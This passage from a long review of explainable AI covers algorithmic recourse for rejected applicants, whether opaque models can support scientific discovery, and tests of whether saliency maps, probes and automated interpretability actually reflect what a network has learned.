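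A simplified version of their example shows why. Each applicant has a hidden number U, equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. If an applicant takes a certain action, one of her features becomes U under law A and 10 − U under law B. Both laws produce every value equally often, so a randomised trial gives the same results under either. Suppose that one applicant's U can be inferred from her present value of that feature, and that it is 0. The action will take her to 0 under law A and to 10 under law B. If the lender requires at least 5, the advice works only under law B. To find out which law holds, one would have to see the same person in the same circumstances both with and without the action. Records from before and after would help only if nothing else about her had changed.

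Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues settle for advice that will probably work. They either average over many plausible causal equations or estimate an action's effect on people similar to the applicant. Both methods still require knowing the causal graph.

### Reasons that an applicant can do something about

American lenders must give the principal reasons when they refuse credit. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) write in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* that many lenders choose those reasons by taking the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon and colleagues propose using a *responsiveness score* instead, the proportion of possible changes to one feature that would get the person accepted. In their example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would accept her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the score for loans is 2/3. Finding a guarantor would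 always get her accepted, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because she can't choose to change it.

They then checked what lenders' letters would contain on three public datasets. On the dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, a logistic regression refused 56.1 per cent of the applicants. Of those refused, 41.0 per cent could reverse the decision by changing one feature, 36.8 per cent had to change several at once, and 22.2 per cent could not reverse it. For 77.3 per cent of the refused applicants, changing only one of the four features that SHAP ranked highest would not reverse the decision, whichever one they changed. For LIME the figure was 92.7 per cent.

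These figures understate how well the two methods perform, because no list of single features could have helped the 59 per cent who had no single-feature option. Among the other 41 per cent, SHAP named at least one useful feature for about 55 per cent and LIME for about 18 per cent, which is still poor. A common remedy is to drop the features that nobody can change, but this raised the proportion of all refused applicants who got a useful feature from SHAP only from 22.7 to 29.7 per cent.

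The SHAP values were correct. A feature can contribute a lot to a score even if no change to that feature alone would move the applicant's score past the threshold. The LendingClub experiment could not detect this problem because it measured how much the predicted risk fell, not whether the decision changed.

A high responsiveness score doesn't show that changing a feature would improve the outcome. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 whom the model would approve only if he earned at least $581 less. His income counts as responsive, but a pay cut is unlikely to improve his chance of repaying. They treat such cases as a pitfall and suggest that letters state how far and in which direction a feature has to change.

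They also suggest withholding explanations from people who cannot change the decision, and notifying developers or regulators instead. But in another of their examples, the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. Under this suggestion, a 65-year-old woman would get no explanation, and so would have no grounds for contesting the decision.

### Improvement-focused recourse

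König and colleagues put the target into the search. Their method looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 | do(a), x₀) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 is the favourable outcome, do(a) means that the person carries out the action, and γ is a chosen level of confidence, such as 0.95. The model's decision h has disappeared from the condition. Only causes of the target can change it, so the method never recommends cough drops. It tells the unvaccinated man with a cough to get vaccinated. (The example treats the vaccine as if it could undo an infection, so it is better to think of his next visit.)

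How confident we can be in the advice depends on how much we know. The causal graph alone gives only the average probability that a vaccinated person is free of Covid, which is 91 per cent. With the full equations, we can also use this man's symptoms, which make it almost certain that he is infected. In this simulation, anyone who catches Covid without the vaccine would have been free of it with the vaccine, so his own probability is above 99 per cent.

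Improvement is of little use to someone the hospital still turns away. Suppose a model accepts people whose predictions are above a threshold t, and its average prediction for those who take the recommended action matches their real chance of improvement, γ. König and colleagues prove that their chance of acceptance is then at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, that is at least 90 per cent.

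They tested the method in four simulated worlds, where they knew the true equations. The table compares counterfactual advice with individual improvement-focused advice at γ = 0.95. "Refitted" models are other models of similar accuracy trained on the same data.

| Simulated world | Counterfactual: improved | Counterfactual: accepted by refitted models | Improvement-focused: improved | Improvement-focused: accepted by refitted models |
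|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features cause the target | 41% | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| One feature is an effect of the target | 17% | 67% | 96% | 98% |
| Programming skill | 0% | 76% | 98% | 98% |
| Covid | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% |

The original model accepted at least 98 per cent of the people who followed counterfactual advice. In the programming example, this advice was for job applicants to polish their profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub, for instance by adding contributions, while the improvement-focused method's advice was to get a degree or more experience. Counterfactual advice did badly at improving outcomes even where every feature was a cause, because it recommends only enough change to bring the predicted probability of a favourable outcome to 50 per cent, and about half of the people at that point still have the unfavourable outcome.

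König and colleagues say that other models are unlikely to accept people who follow advice aimed only at acceptance. But in their experiments, refitted models accepted between 60 and 100 per cent of the people who followed counterfactuals, a milder result than that claim suggests. In the Covid setting, acceptance held up slightly better after refitting for people who gamed the model than for people who improved. Improvement also took more effort, about eight times as much as following the counterfactuals in the programming setting, although they set the effort values themselves. All these results assume correct causal knowledge, which the researchers admit is rarely available.

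### Retraining on people who followed the advice

Refitting on old data is an easy test, because nobody in those data has acted on the advice yet. König and colleagues also retrained the hospital's model on 2,000 visitors from before the advice and 2,000 from after it. Many infected people now had no symptoms, so the model's weight on having no symptoms fell from 5.1 to 3.3. An unvaccinated visitor without symptoms now scored −1.5, which is an 18 per cent predicted chance of being uninfected. Cough drops now got people admitted only if they were already vaccinated, as about 13 per cent of those the first model had turned away were.

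*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) formally requires that if advice gets someone accepted by the original model, the updated model accept them too, however much of its new data comes from people who acted on the advice. Advice to change causes has an advantage because, as König and colleagues prove, such changes don't alter the relation between the features and the target, provided that no unobserved factor affects several of the variables at once. That condition can easily fail, as with the pneumonia records, in which treatment was not recorded.

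Even real improvement may not be enough when places are limited. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, points out that if many rejected people raise their scores, the threshold for acceptance can rise too, even though the scoring model hasn't changed. If a lender makes 100 loans a year to the 100 highest scorers, 150 people who reach last year's cutoff can't all get one. König and colleagues' claim that real improvement leads to acceptance under any accurate model therefore holds only if there is room for everyone who improves.

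One response is to recommend larger changes, so that the advice still works after the model is updated. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) objects that this puts the burden on applicants, and proposes that developers instead choose an updated model under which earlier advice still works. A large Rashomon set would give them many models to choose from. This can't work in the cough-drop example, however, because any model that kept admitting people who had merely hidden their symptoms would be much less accurate on the new visitors.

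### The applicant's case and the lender's

A rejected applicant needs approval from this lender's model, and may need the loan this month. Advice aimed only at the decision is usually easier to follow, and it doesn't require anyone to know what causes repayment. It can also help people who have nothing to improve. Of the visitors with symptoms, 5 per cent don't have Covid, and for them cough drops correct the model's mistake. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task. For people who want to contest a decision, they would add counterfactuals about features such as country of origin, which a model may have linked to Covid only through a spurious association.

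The lender objects to advice that changes only the model's decision because it wants borrowers who repay. If it promises to honour advice that doesn't make applicants more likely to repay, it makes "a binding commitment to misclassification", König and colleagues argue. If it promises nothing, applicants may put money and effort into changes that have no effect on the next version's decision. A lender could instead make its model rely less on features that are easy to manipulate, but these can be highly predictive, as the symptoms are, so the model may become less accurate. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes designing the model and the advice together, and reports less incentive for gaming and better predictions. This also requires knowing how people's actions affect the real outcome.

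A lender without this knowledge can still give honest advice about its own decision. König and colleagues say that recourse should either stay valid indefinitely or have a clear expiry date. In a letter, the lender could tell the applicant that its present model would accept her with a balance of $30,000, that the offer is valid for six months, and that the lender doesn't claim the extra savings would make her more likely to repay.

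## When can a model be used to learn about the world?

To give advice that improves an outcome, a lender or hospital must know what causes that outcome. If they don't know, they may hope to learn it from their model. Scientists have the same hope when they train a neural network on data that no theory explains. They can't interpret most of these networks, and may naturally assume that this is what keeps them from learning the causes.

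Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people can use a model they don't understand to understand something in the world, provided they have enough evidence that connects the two. She calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty* and considers it the main obstacle to this kind of understanding.

One of her examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, which is easy to understand. Schelling put two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest free square whenever more than 70 per cent of its neighbours were of the other type. He continued until no coin had to move. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule let a coin stay when up to 70 per cent of its neighbours were of the other type.

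The model shows that mild preferences alone could segregate a city, but not that this has happened in any real one. Sullivan argues that if institutional racism had caused all real segregation, the model would explain none of it, however well people understood the rule. Many years later, researchers found limited evidence that such preferences do affect where people live. This evidence gave people a reason to use the model to explain segregation in real cities, though it revealed nothing new about the model itself.

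Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises skin cancer in photographs of moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer and use it to decide when to take a biopsy, so a new visual pattern from this network would be a promising lead.

Another network, Deep Patient, predicts from medical records which diseases a person will develop. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its makers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often people are tested doesn't single out those who will get it. Sullivan infers that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. The link between its predictions and the causes of disease is therefore weak, for much the same reason as in the pneumonia records.

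The last network used photographs from dating sites. Given five pictures each of two men, one gay and one straight, it could tell which was which 91 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent of the time for women. Its makers presented this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But they noted that the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network can't explain why people differ in orientation. It is no more opaque than the cancer network, so opacity can't account for the difference between them.

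### How much of the model must one understand?

Sullivan's comparison supports her claim that the link matters. It is weaker evidence that opacity doesn't matter, because her case against the dating-site network depends on knowing that it used grooming. If nobody had found that out, the hormone theory would have looked better supported than it was.

Sullivan accepts that people need a rough idea of what a network relies on. She thinks saliency maps and similar tests can provide it, for instance by showing that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. This seems optimistic, because many common methods gave high scores to suppressor variables.

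Most of Sullivan's argument holds if we distinguish how a model works from what it has learned. Boge and Mosig call ignorance of what a model has learned *what-opacity*, and point out that it affects the model's link to the world. A biologist doesn't need to know the millions of weights in a network, but she can't look for evidence that a pattern exists in nature if she doesn't know which pattern the network uses.

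Beisbart objects instead, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, that an accurate network may not contain an explanation at all. He describes an ensemble of 32 networks, built with almost no meteorology, whose weather forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European weather centre. But a person who learns from such a network that a storm is coming doesn't learn why. According to Beisbart, to understand why, she would need a broadly correct argument that the storm will come, based for instance on a law or a cause, with nothing irrelevant in it. She would also need grounds for accepting the argument and the ability to reason with it. Scientists typically don't know whether a network contains such an argument.

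Beisbart accepts that scientists can still use networks to infer parts of an explanation. According to Boge, they can do this by studying how a network gets its results and learning a new method from it, or by building a separate theoretical model that matches the network's predictions in terms they understand. Physicists have tried the second approach by looking for physically meaningful variables that reproduce a network's decisions, although Boge notes that they have worked with data already well understood.

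In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) thinks Sullivan has misidentified what is uncertain. Schelling made up his rule and the evidence came later, whereas a machine-learning model is based on data from the start. Jensen argues that the uncertainty is usually about the causal mechanism behind the dependencies a model has found, and she calls this *mechanism uncertainty*. She compares such models to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity but not what produces it.

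The pneumonia model fits her description well. Nobody doubted that the asthmatics in the records died less often, and the question was why. The dating-site network fits it less well, because people who post pictures on such sites may not resemble everyone else, so even the association may not hold in general.

A model can predict well and still leave the mechanism behind the data uncertain. In a 2026 *Position* paper on scientific discovery, McCormick argues that when data have very many variables, and many of these only stand in for what scientists care about, incompatible mechanisms can produce almost the same observations. This resembles the Rashomon effect, except that the rival accounts differ about nature, not only about which formula predicts best. McCormick concludes that neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation is enough to show that someone has discovered a mechanism.

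Sullivan has since qualified her view in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, which argues that the required evidence depends on *inductive risk*, the risk of harm from accepting a claim that turns out to be false. When this risk is greater, people need stronger evidence for the link and a more transparent model. On this view, scientists might know enough about the cancer network to use it in choosing which moles to study, but not enough to rely on it to decide which patients need no biopsy.

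### Models whose parts stand for something

*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) explains why scientists found it easier to learn about the world from older models. In Newton's model of two bodies attracting each other, every symbol stands for something, such as the mass of a body or the distance between the two. The paper calls such a model *elementwise representational*. One can learn about the bodies by examining the parts of the model one by one.

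Their running example is a researcher called Laura, who studies pupils in Portuguese schools. She has 32 facts about each pupil, and the grades run from 0 to 20. She starts with a linear model that predicts the grade in mathematics from the grade in Portuguese:

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 xₚ

Here xₚ is the number of points by which a pupil's Portuguese grade exceeds the average of 12.55. A pupil with an average Portuguese grade can expect 10.46 in maths, and each additional point in Portuguese goes with another 0.77 points in maths. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.77 is 0.63 to 0.91, so Laura can say the two grades are clearly related, if the relation is linear and the model's other assumptions hold.

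Laura then trains a three-layer neural network on all the features. The mean squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so a typical error shrinks from 4 points to about 3. Some of the gain may come from the additional features rather than the network's flexibility, since the linear model used only the Portuguese grade.

The network is more accurate, but its weights don't stand for anything about pupils. A large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. Freiesleben and colleagues also show a unit from an image network that responds to the heads of cats, the bodies of cars, and bees. They conclude that such a model represents the world only as a whole, through how it turns inputs into outputs, and that looking for meaning in its individual parts is hopeless.

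### The auditor and the scientist

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about explanation methods arises because people don't separate two reasons for studying a whole model. In a *model audit*, people study a model to learn about the model itself, for instance to find faults or unlawful behaviour. In *scientific inference*, they study it to learn about the process that produced its data.

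An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against facts or norms she already has. She may want to know how it treats combinations of features that never occur, or what happens when she alters one of its internal parts. A scientist approaches the model with more trust, because she hopes it has learned something she doesn't know. She can use only properties of the model that correspond to something in the world.

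Freiesleben and colleagues think the model should go through several rounds of auditing and improvement before the scientist trusts it. But an audit can catch only mistakes that someone can recognise, as the doctors did with asthma. Suppose the pneumonia model had instead assigned a low risk to patients with an unusual blood value, and doctors didn't know how that value affected risk. An auditor would have had nothing to compare this with, and a scientist would have needed new evidence about patients to tell whether it was a discovery or another effect of how the hospital treats people.

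### From a network to a claim about pupils

Freiesleben and colleagues propose five steps for scientific inference, which begin with the question instead of the model. Laura wants to know how language skills and maths skills are related. She first turns this into a precise question about the pupils: what maths grade Y should one expect, on average, from those with a given Portuguese grade Xₚ? In symbols, she wants to find

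Q = E[Y | Xₚ]

The next step is to check whether even a perfect model could answer the question. A network trained to minimise the squared error approximates

m(X) = E[Y | X]

which is the average maths grade among pupils who share all their features X. This is more specific than what Laura asked, because X includes age, parents' education and much else. She can get rid of the other features with the *tower rule*, according to which averaging the averages of subgroups, weighted by their size, gives the average of the whole group:

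E[Y | Xₚ] = E[ m(X) | Xₚ ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only other feature is whether a pupil studies regularly. Of the pupils with a 12 in Portuguese, three-quarters study regularly and average 12 in maths, while the rest average 8. The answer for a Portuguese grade of 12 is then 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 11.

Laura has to take the weights from the pupils who got a 12 in Portuguese. If only half of all pupils studied regularly and she used that proportion, she would get 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 8 = 10, which is the wrong answer. So she needs to know how the other features are distributed among pupils with each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues call a question *identifiable* if a perfect model and such knowledge together determine the answer.

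Some questions about the world can't be answered by analysing a model, because its output leaves out the information needed. Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia model to output only "dies" or "survives", and the training minimises the number of wrong predictions. A perfect model of this type outputs "survives" for everyone whose risk of death is below 50 per cent, so no analysis of it can show whether the risk at a certain age is 2 per cent or 20.

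In the third step, Laura applies the same calculation to the network she actually has, m̂, in place of the perfect model:

g(m̂)(xₚ) = E[ m̂(X) | Xₚ = xₚ ]

The resulting curve is a *conditional partial dependence plot*, also called an M-plot, which was one of the few methods that gave the suppressor variable a score of exactly zero. Freiesleben and colleagues require the calculation to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the model changes the answer only a little. A nearly perfect network will then give a nearly correct answer.

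The fourth step is to estimate the curve from a limited number of pupils. Laura averages the network's predictions for all pupils with a given Portuguese grade. Because some grades are rare, she adds six copies of her data, each with every Portuguese grade shifted up or down by 1, 2 or 3 points. She reasons that pupils' performance varies from day to day and teachers mark inconsistently. The copies make the curve smoother, but the average for a grade of 12 then also includes pupils who really got a 9 or a 15, with their other features unchanged.

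The curve suggests that the maths grade depends strongly on the Portuguese grade only between 8 and 17. The last step is to find out how far to trust it. The answer may be wrong because the network differs from the perfect model, which is the *model error*, or because Laura has only a sample of pupils over whom to average, which is the *estimation error*:

model error = d( g(m), g(m̂) )

estimation error = d( g(m̂), ĝ(m̂) )

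Here ĝ is the estimate from her data, and d is the distance between two answers. Laura can't calculate either error exactly, but she can retrain the network and redo the averages on different samples to see how much the curve changes. It hardly changes between grades of 8 and 17 but changes a great deal outside that range, and very few pupils scored below 8. The flat ends of the curve are therefore not evidence about the weakest or the best pupils. Most of the uncertainty comes from the model error, so averaging over more pupils without improving the network wouldn't help much.

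### An assumption that nobody can test

Laura's confidence intervals for the total error are valid only if her training method is *unbiased*, meaning that networks trained on many different samples would on average equal the perfect model. Freiesleben and colleagues call this a strong assumption and say it can't be tested.

Suppose every network Laura trains predicts one point too low for good pupils, because her settings favour gentle curves. The retrained networks will agree with one another, and she will report a narrow interval around a wrong answer. Repeating the training measures how much the networks differ, but it doesn't measure an error they all share.

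Laura could discover the mistake by comparing the predictions with the real maths grades of pupils she had left out of the training data. But if she has enough real grades for that, she can average them for each Portuguese grade without the network. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that the example doesn't require machine learning. They recommend the procedure for cases where the features are easy to collect but the target is hard to measure or lies in the future. The network is most useful in those cases, but there are also few real outcomes to check it against.

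The procedure does settle some of the disputes about methods. Freiesleben and colleagues list eight types of question about the world and the existing methods that could answer them, four of which appear here:

| Question about the world | Method |
|---|---|
| What is the best estimate of the target if one knows only this feature? | Conditional partial dependence plot |
| How much worse would the best prediction be without this feature? | Conditional feature importance |
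| What is this feature's fair share of the best prediction for one case? | Observational Shapley value |
| Under which realistic conditions, similar to this case, would a given outcome occur? | Counterfactuals limited to realistic cases |

In 2022, they knew of no method for two of the eight. The list favours methods that preserve the relations among features, because a scientist learns little about pupils from combinations of features that no pupil has.

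### From association to cause

Laura's network represents associations, and so does every curve she derives from it. Even a perfect answer to her question therefore wouldn't show that lessons in Portuguese improve pupils' maths.

With further assumptions, she can sometimes infer a cause from an association. In the invented example, pupils with a 12 in Portuguese average 11 in maths. Suppose that regular study improves both grades and that nothing else affects both. If extra lessons brought everyone's Portuguese grade to 12 without changing who studies regularly, half of the pupils would still study regularly, and the average maths grade would be 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 8 = 10. The equal weights are correct here, although they were wrong for the question about association.

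This second calculation is the ordinary partial dependence plot, which combines each Portuguese grade with the other features of all pupils. Freiesleben and colleagues explain that the plot gives a causal effect if the model is optimal and the other features meet the *backdoor criterion*. Roughly, these features must account for everything that influences both grades, and must not include anything that the Portuguese grade influences. We can't check this from the grades. If some pupils concentrate better than others and the records don't show this, the calculation will count part of the effect of concentration as an effect of the lessons.

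A causal reading is also justified if the features are causally independent of one another and all cause the target, but this is rare in schools and hospitals. Data from experiments can help too, because the researchers have changed something themselves.

### Discoveries and the tests behind them

Boge and Mosig argue that explanation methods can contribute to science when researchers build them into a process of investigation, and that their outputs should then be testable. A scientist needs to derive a prediction from the explanation that she can check against observations outside the model and that might turn out to be false, since comparing the explanation with the model is only an audit. If asthmatics survived pneumonia because they received intensive care early, for example, admission logs should show that they reached it sooner than other patients, and their survival advantage should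 shrink or disappear when they are compared with patients who had the same treatment.

Felix Wong and colleagues ran tests of this kind in a search for antibiotics, reported in *Nature* in December 2023. They measured how 39,312 compounds affected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and how toxic the compounds were to human cells. Neural networks trained on the results then scored about 12 million other compounds. Wong and colleagues looked for small parts of the molecules that could explain the high scores, and used these parts to define possible new classes of antibiotic.

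Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that those that worked came disproportionately from the classes they had defined. One class was effective against MRSA, a form of the bacterium that resists common antibiotics, and reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice. They needed these experiments to find the right answer, whereas Chen and colleagues already knew the right answer in their gene-ranking simulation because they had written it into the data.

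These experiments tested the claim that compounds with a certain part tend to stop the bacterium. This is a claim about chemistry, so it could be true even if the explanation were unfaithful and the networks had arrived at their scores in some other way. A faithful explanation is still useful in a search like this because it conveys whatever the networks have learned, but it doesn't replace the experiment. Knowing which part of a molecule matters also doesn't show how the compound harms bacteria.

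The link between model and world is unusually strong in chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Its data came from games played under the actual rules of chess, so no hidden treatment or careless record-keeping could mislead it. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the program's internal activity for concepts and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games.

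Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. All four did better the second time. With so few players, practice or chance could explain part of the improvement. The correct solutions were the moves AlphaZero chose, so the experiment mainly shows that people can learn to find the moves the program chooses. The program's strength is separate evidence that these moves are good chess. A more direct test would measure whether the grandmasters won more games with the new ideas.

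In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, Elana Simon and James Zou studied a protein model called ESM-2, which learned from protein sequences by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few units, each of which may be readable. One unit responded to the Nudix box, a short sequence found in a family of enzymes. It also responded strongly to a protein whose entry in the Swiss-Prot database didn't mention a Nudix box. Simon and Zou then checked another database, InterPro, and found one listed for that protein.

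It is a small discovery, since biologists had already recorded the motif elsewhere. But it was a claim about a protein, and the second database could have contradicted it. InterPro identifies motifs largely by comparing sequences, so its agreement is good evidence that the protein contains the sequence. Finding out what the protein does in a cell would require an experiment. The result also suggests that Freiesleben and colleagues were too pessimistic about the parts of a network, although the parts Simon and Zou could read were constructed by the autoencoder and were not the network's original units.

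## How can one tell that an explanation is about the model at all?

People can also make the opposite mistake to the one about asthma, and report a fact about an input, the data or a stand-in as a fact about the model. This could easily happen with saliency maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared them with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that draws a line wherever a picture's brightness changes sharply and needs no model or training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's drawings of the same photographs. The outline of a bird seems a good explanation of why a network answered "bird", even if the program that drew it never ran the network.

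### Randomising a network's weights

Adebayo and colleagues suggested replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map of what the original network learned should change a great deal. They started at the output end of Inception v3, an image classifier, and randomised one block of layers at a time until no learned weights were left, which took 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes.

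Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, a method based on the network's last convolutional layer, changed when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map however many layers were randomized, as did its combination with GradCAM.

Integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient still showed the bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the researchers ranked pixels by signed score, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost at once.

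Multiplying the gradients by the input can make the maps from a trained network and a random one look alike. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 9, 8 and 0, and the trained network's gradients are 0.3, 0.7, −0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0, 6.3, −1.6 and 0. With random weights, the gradients might be −0.6, −0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the products 0, −3.6, 4 and 0. Both maps highlight the two bright pixels, because the input is zero everywhere else. The products differ in size and have opposite signs, but many maps don't show the signs.

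In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, though it could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. This test concerns the world as well as the model. If a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the real diagnoses, those explanations could not be about how scans relate to diagnoses.

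### Was the test fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of pictures. An image of a digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for the trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight it. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one task, they joined a picture from one group of classes, such as an espresso, to one from another group, such as a baboon, and trained a network to name only the first picture's class. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one.

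So guided backpropagation depends on the network, at least in some tasks. But a developer with an ordinary classifier and an ordinary photograph of a bird is still in the situation that Adebayo and colleagues tested. If an untrained network would have given her the same map, the map is no evidence of what her network learned in training. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on it, but they worry that the test is too weak to help choose among the methods that pass.

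Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a useless map can get the best score. A common measure of the similarity between two maps A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of random dots have a covariance of about zero, so this measure rates them as very different, which counts as a success. Gradient maps of deep networks look rather like noise, and Binder and colleagues think this partly explains why they do so well.

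They also argue that a good explanation shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are random. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ stands for the lower layers and g for the upper ones. If φ ignores a patch of grass, no g can respond to it, and the grass should get a score near zero before and after g is randomized. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change. It isn't enough by itself to defend guided backpropagation, whose maps also stayed the same when every layer, including those in φ, was random.

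Binder and colleagues report that guided backpropagation does better than the gradient methods in deletion tests on images, so its maps seem to reflect some of what a network responds to.

Researchers still use weight randomisation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier, finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and takes this to suggest that the model actually uses the highlighted regions. That conclusion is too strong, because maps of random dots would also have passed the test.

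### Planting the right answer

Some researchers construct data for which they know what a correct map would look like. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, collected photographs of pairs of bird species that are hard to tell apart and gave each photograph one of two labels at random. They then altered every photograph that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. Only the alteration could predict the label, so an accurate network must have used it.

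Of the 100 networks trained, 70 were right more than 95 per cent of the time. A correct map would give nearly all its importance to the region where alterations could occur. None of the five methods tested did so consistently, not even the gradient and GradCAM, which had passed the weight test. SHAP did best, giving these regions 69 per cent of the importance on average. The regions covered 40 per cent of the image, so a random map would have given them 40 per cent.

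One has to plant such answers carefully. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a map that ignored the centre would have been correct. (Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem because they accept importance anywhere in the altered region.) Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of their networks by hand. One network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, and only recognises certain colours and counts their pixels. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but gave opposite signs to the scores of some neighbouring pixels that were similar in colour.

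### Probes and control tasks

To find out what information a network contains, researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as its input. If a probe can tell from this activity whether a word is a noun or a verb, the network seems to represent parts of speech. But the probe is also trained, and in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of the probe's success was due to its own training.

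They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
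|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 units could have memorised nearly any set of tags. The choice of measure also affects claims about the network. Linear probes are slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

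Later researchers doubted that the control measures the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74.48 per cent on random tags and looked unselective, although other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that a network's activity can't contain the information needed for a random task. A random tag depends only on the word's identity, which a language model's activity surely contains. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels using the network's activity, and reports that this avoids the tuning that Hewitt and Liang's probes need.

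The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the network "genuinely encodes" a property, but the network may not use that property. The small model f = x₁ ignores x₂, but the two features have a correlation of 0.8, so a probe that reads x₁ inside the model can predict x₂ fairly well. The probe would fail with shuffled labels, so it passes the control even though x₂ plays no part in the output.

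Recent controls rule out more of the shortcuts a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will rescue a failing run when transplanted into it. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 of their main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the labels record the result of an intervention, they tie the probes more closely to what the network does.

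In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes scored between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent on a yes-or-no task, while real probes scored at least 99.97 per cent. This leaves little doubt that the network contains the information. Researchers often test whether a network's performance depends on such information by deleting the direction in its activity that a probe reads and seeing whether performance falls. According to the paper's subtitle, deleting a single direction is not a test of necessity. A network that holds the same information in several directions can lose one of them and still perform the task.

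### Readable units in networks that have learned nothing

A sparse autoencoder can split a network's activity into tens of thousands of units, too many for people to inspect, so researchers give a language model passages in which a unit is active and have it describe the unit. They then mark some words in other passages, and the language model predicts from the description whether these are the words that activate the unit. A high score suggests that the unit has a clear meaning.

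Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and scored 100 units from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. As a control, they replaced the numerical code for each word with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

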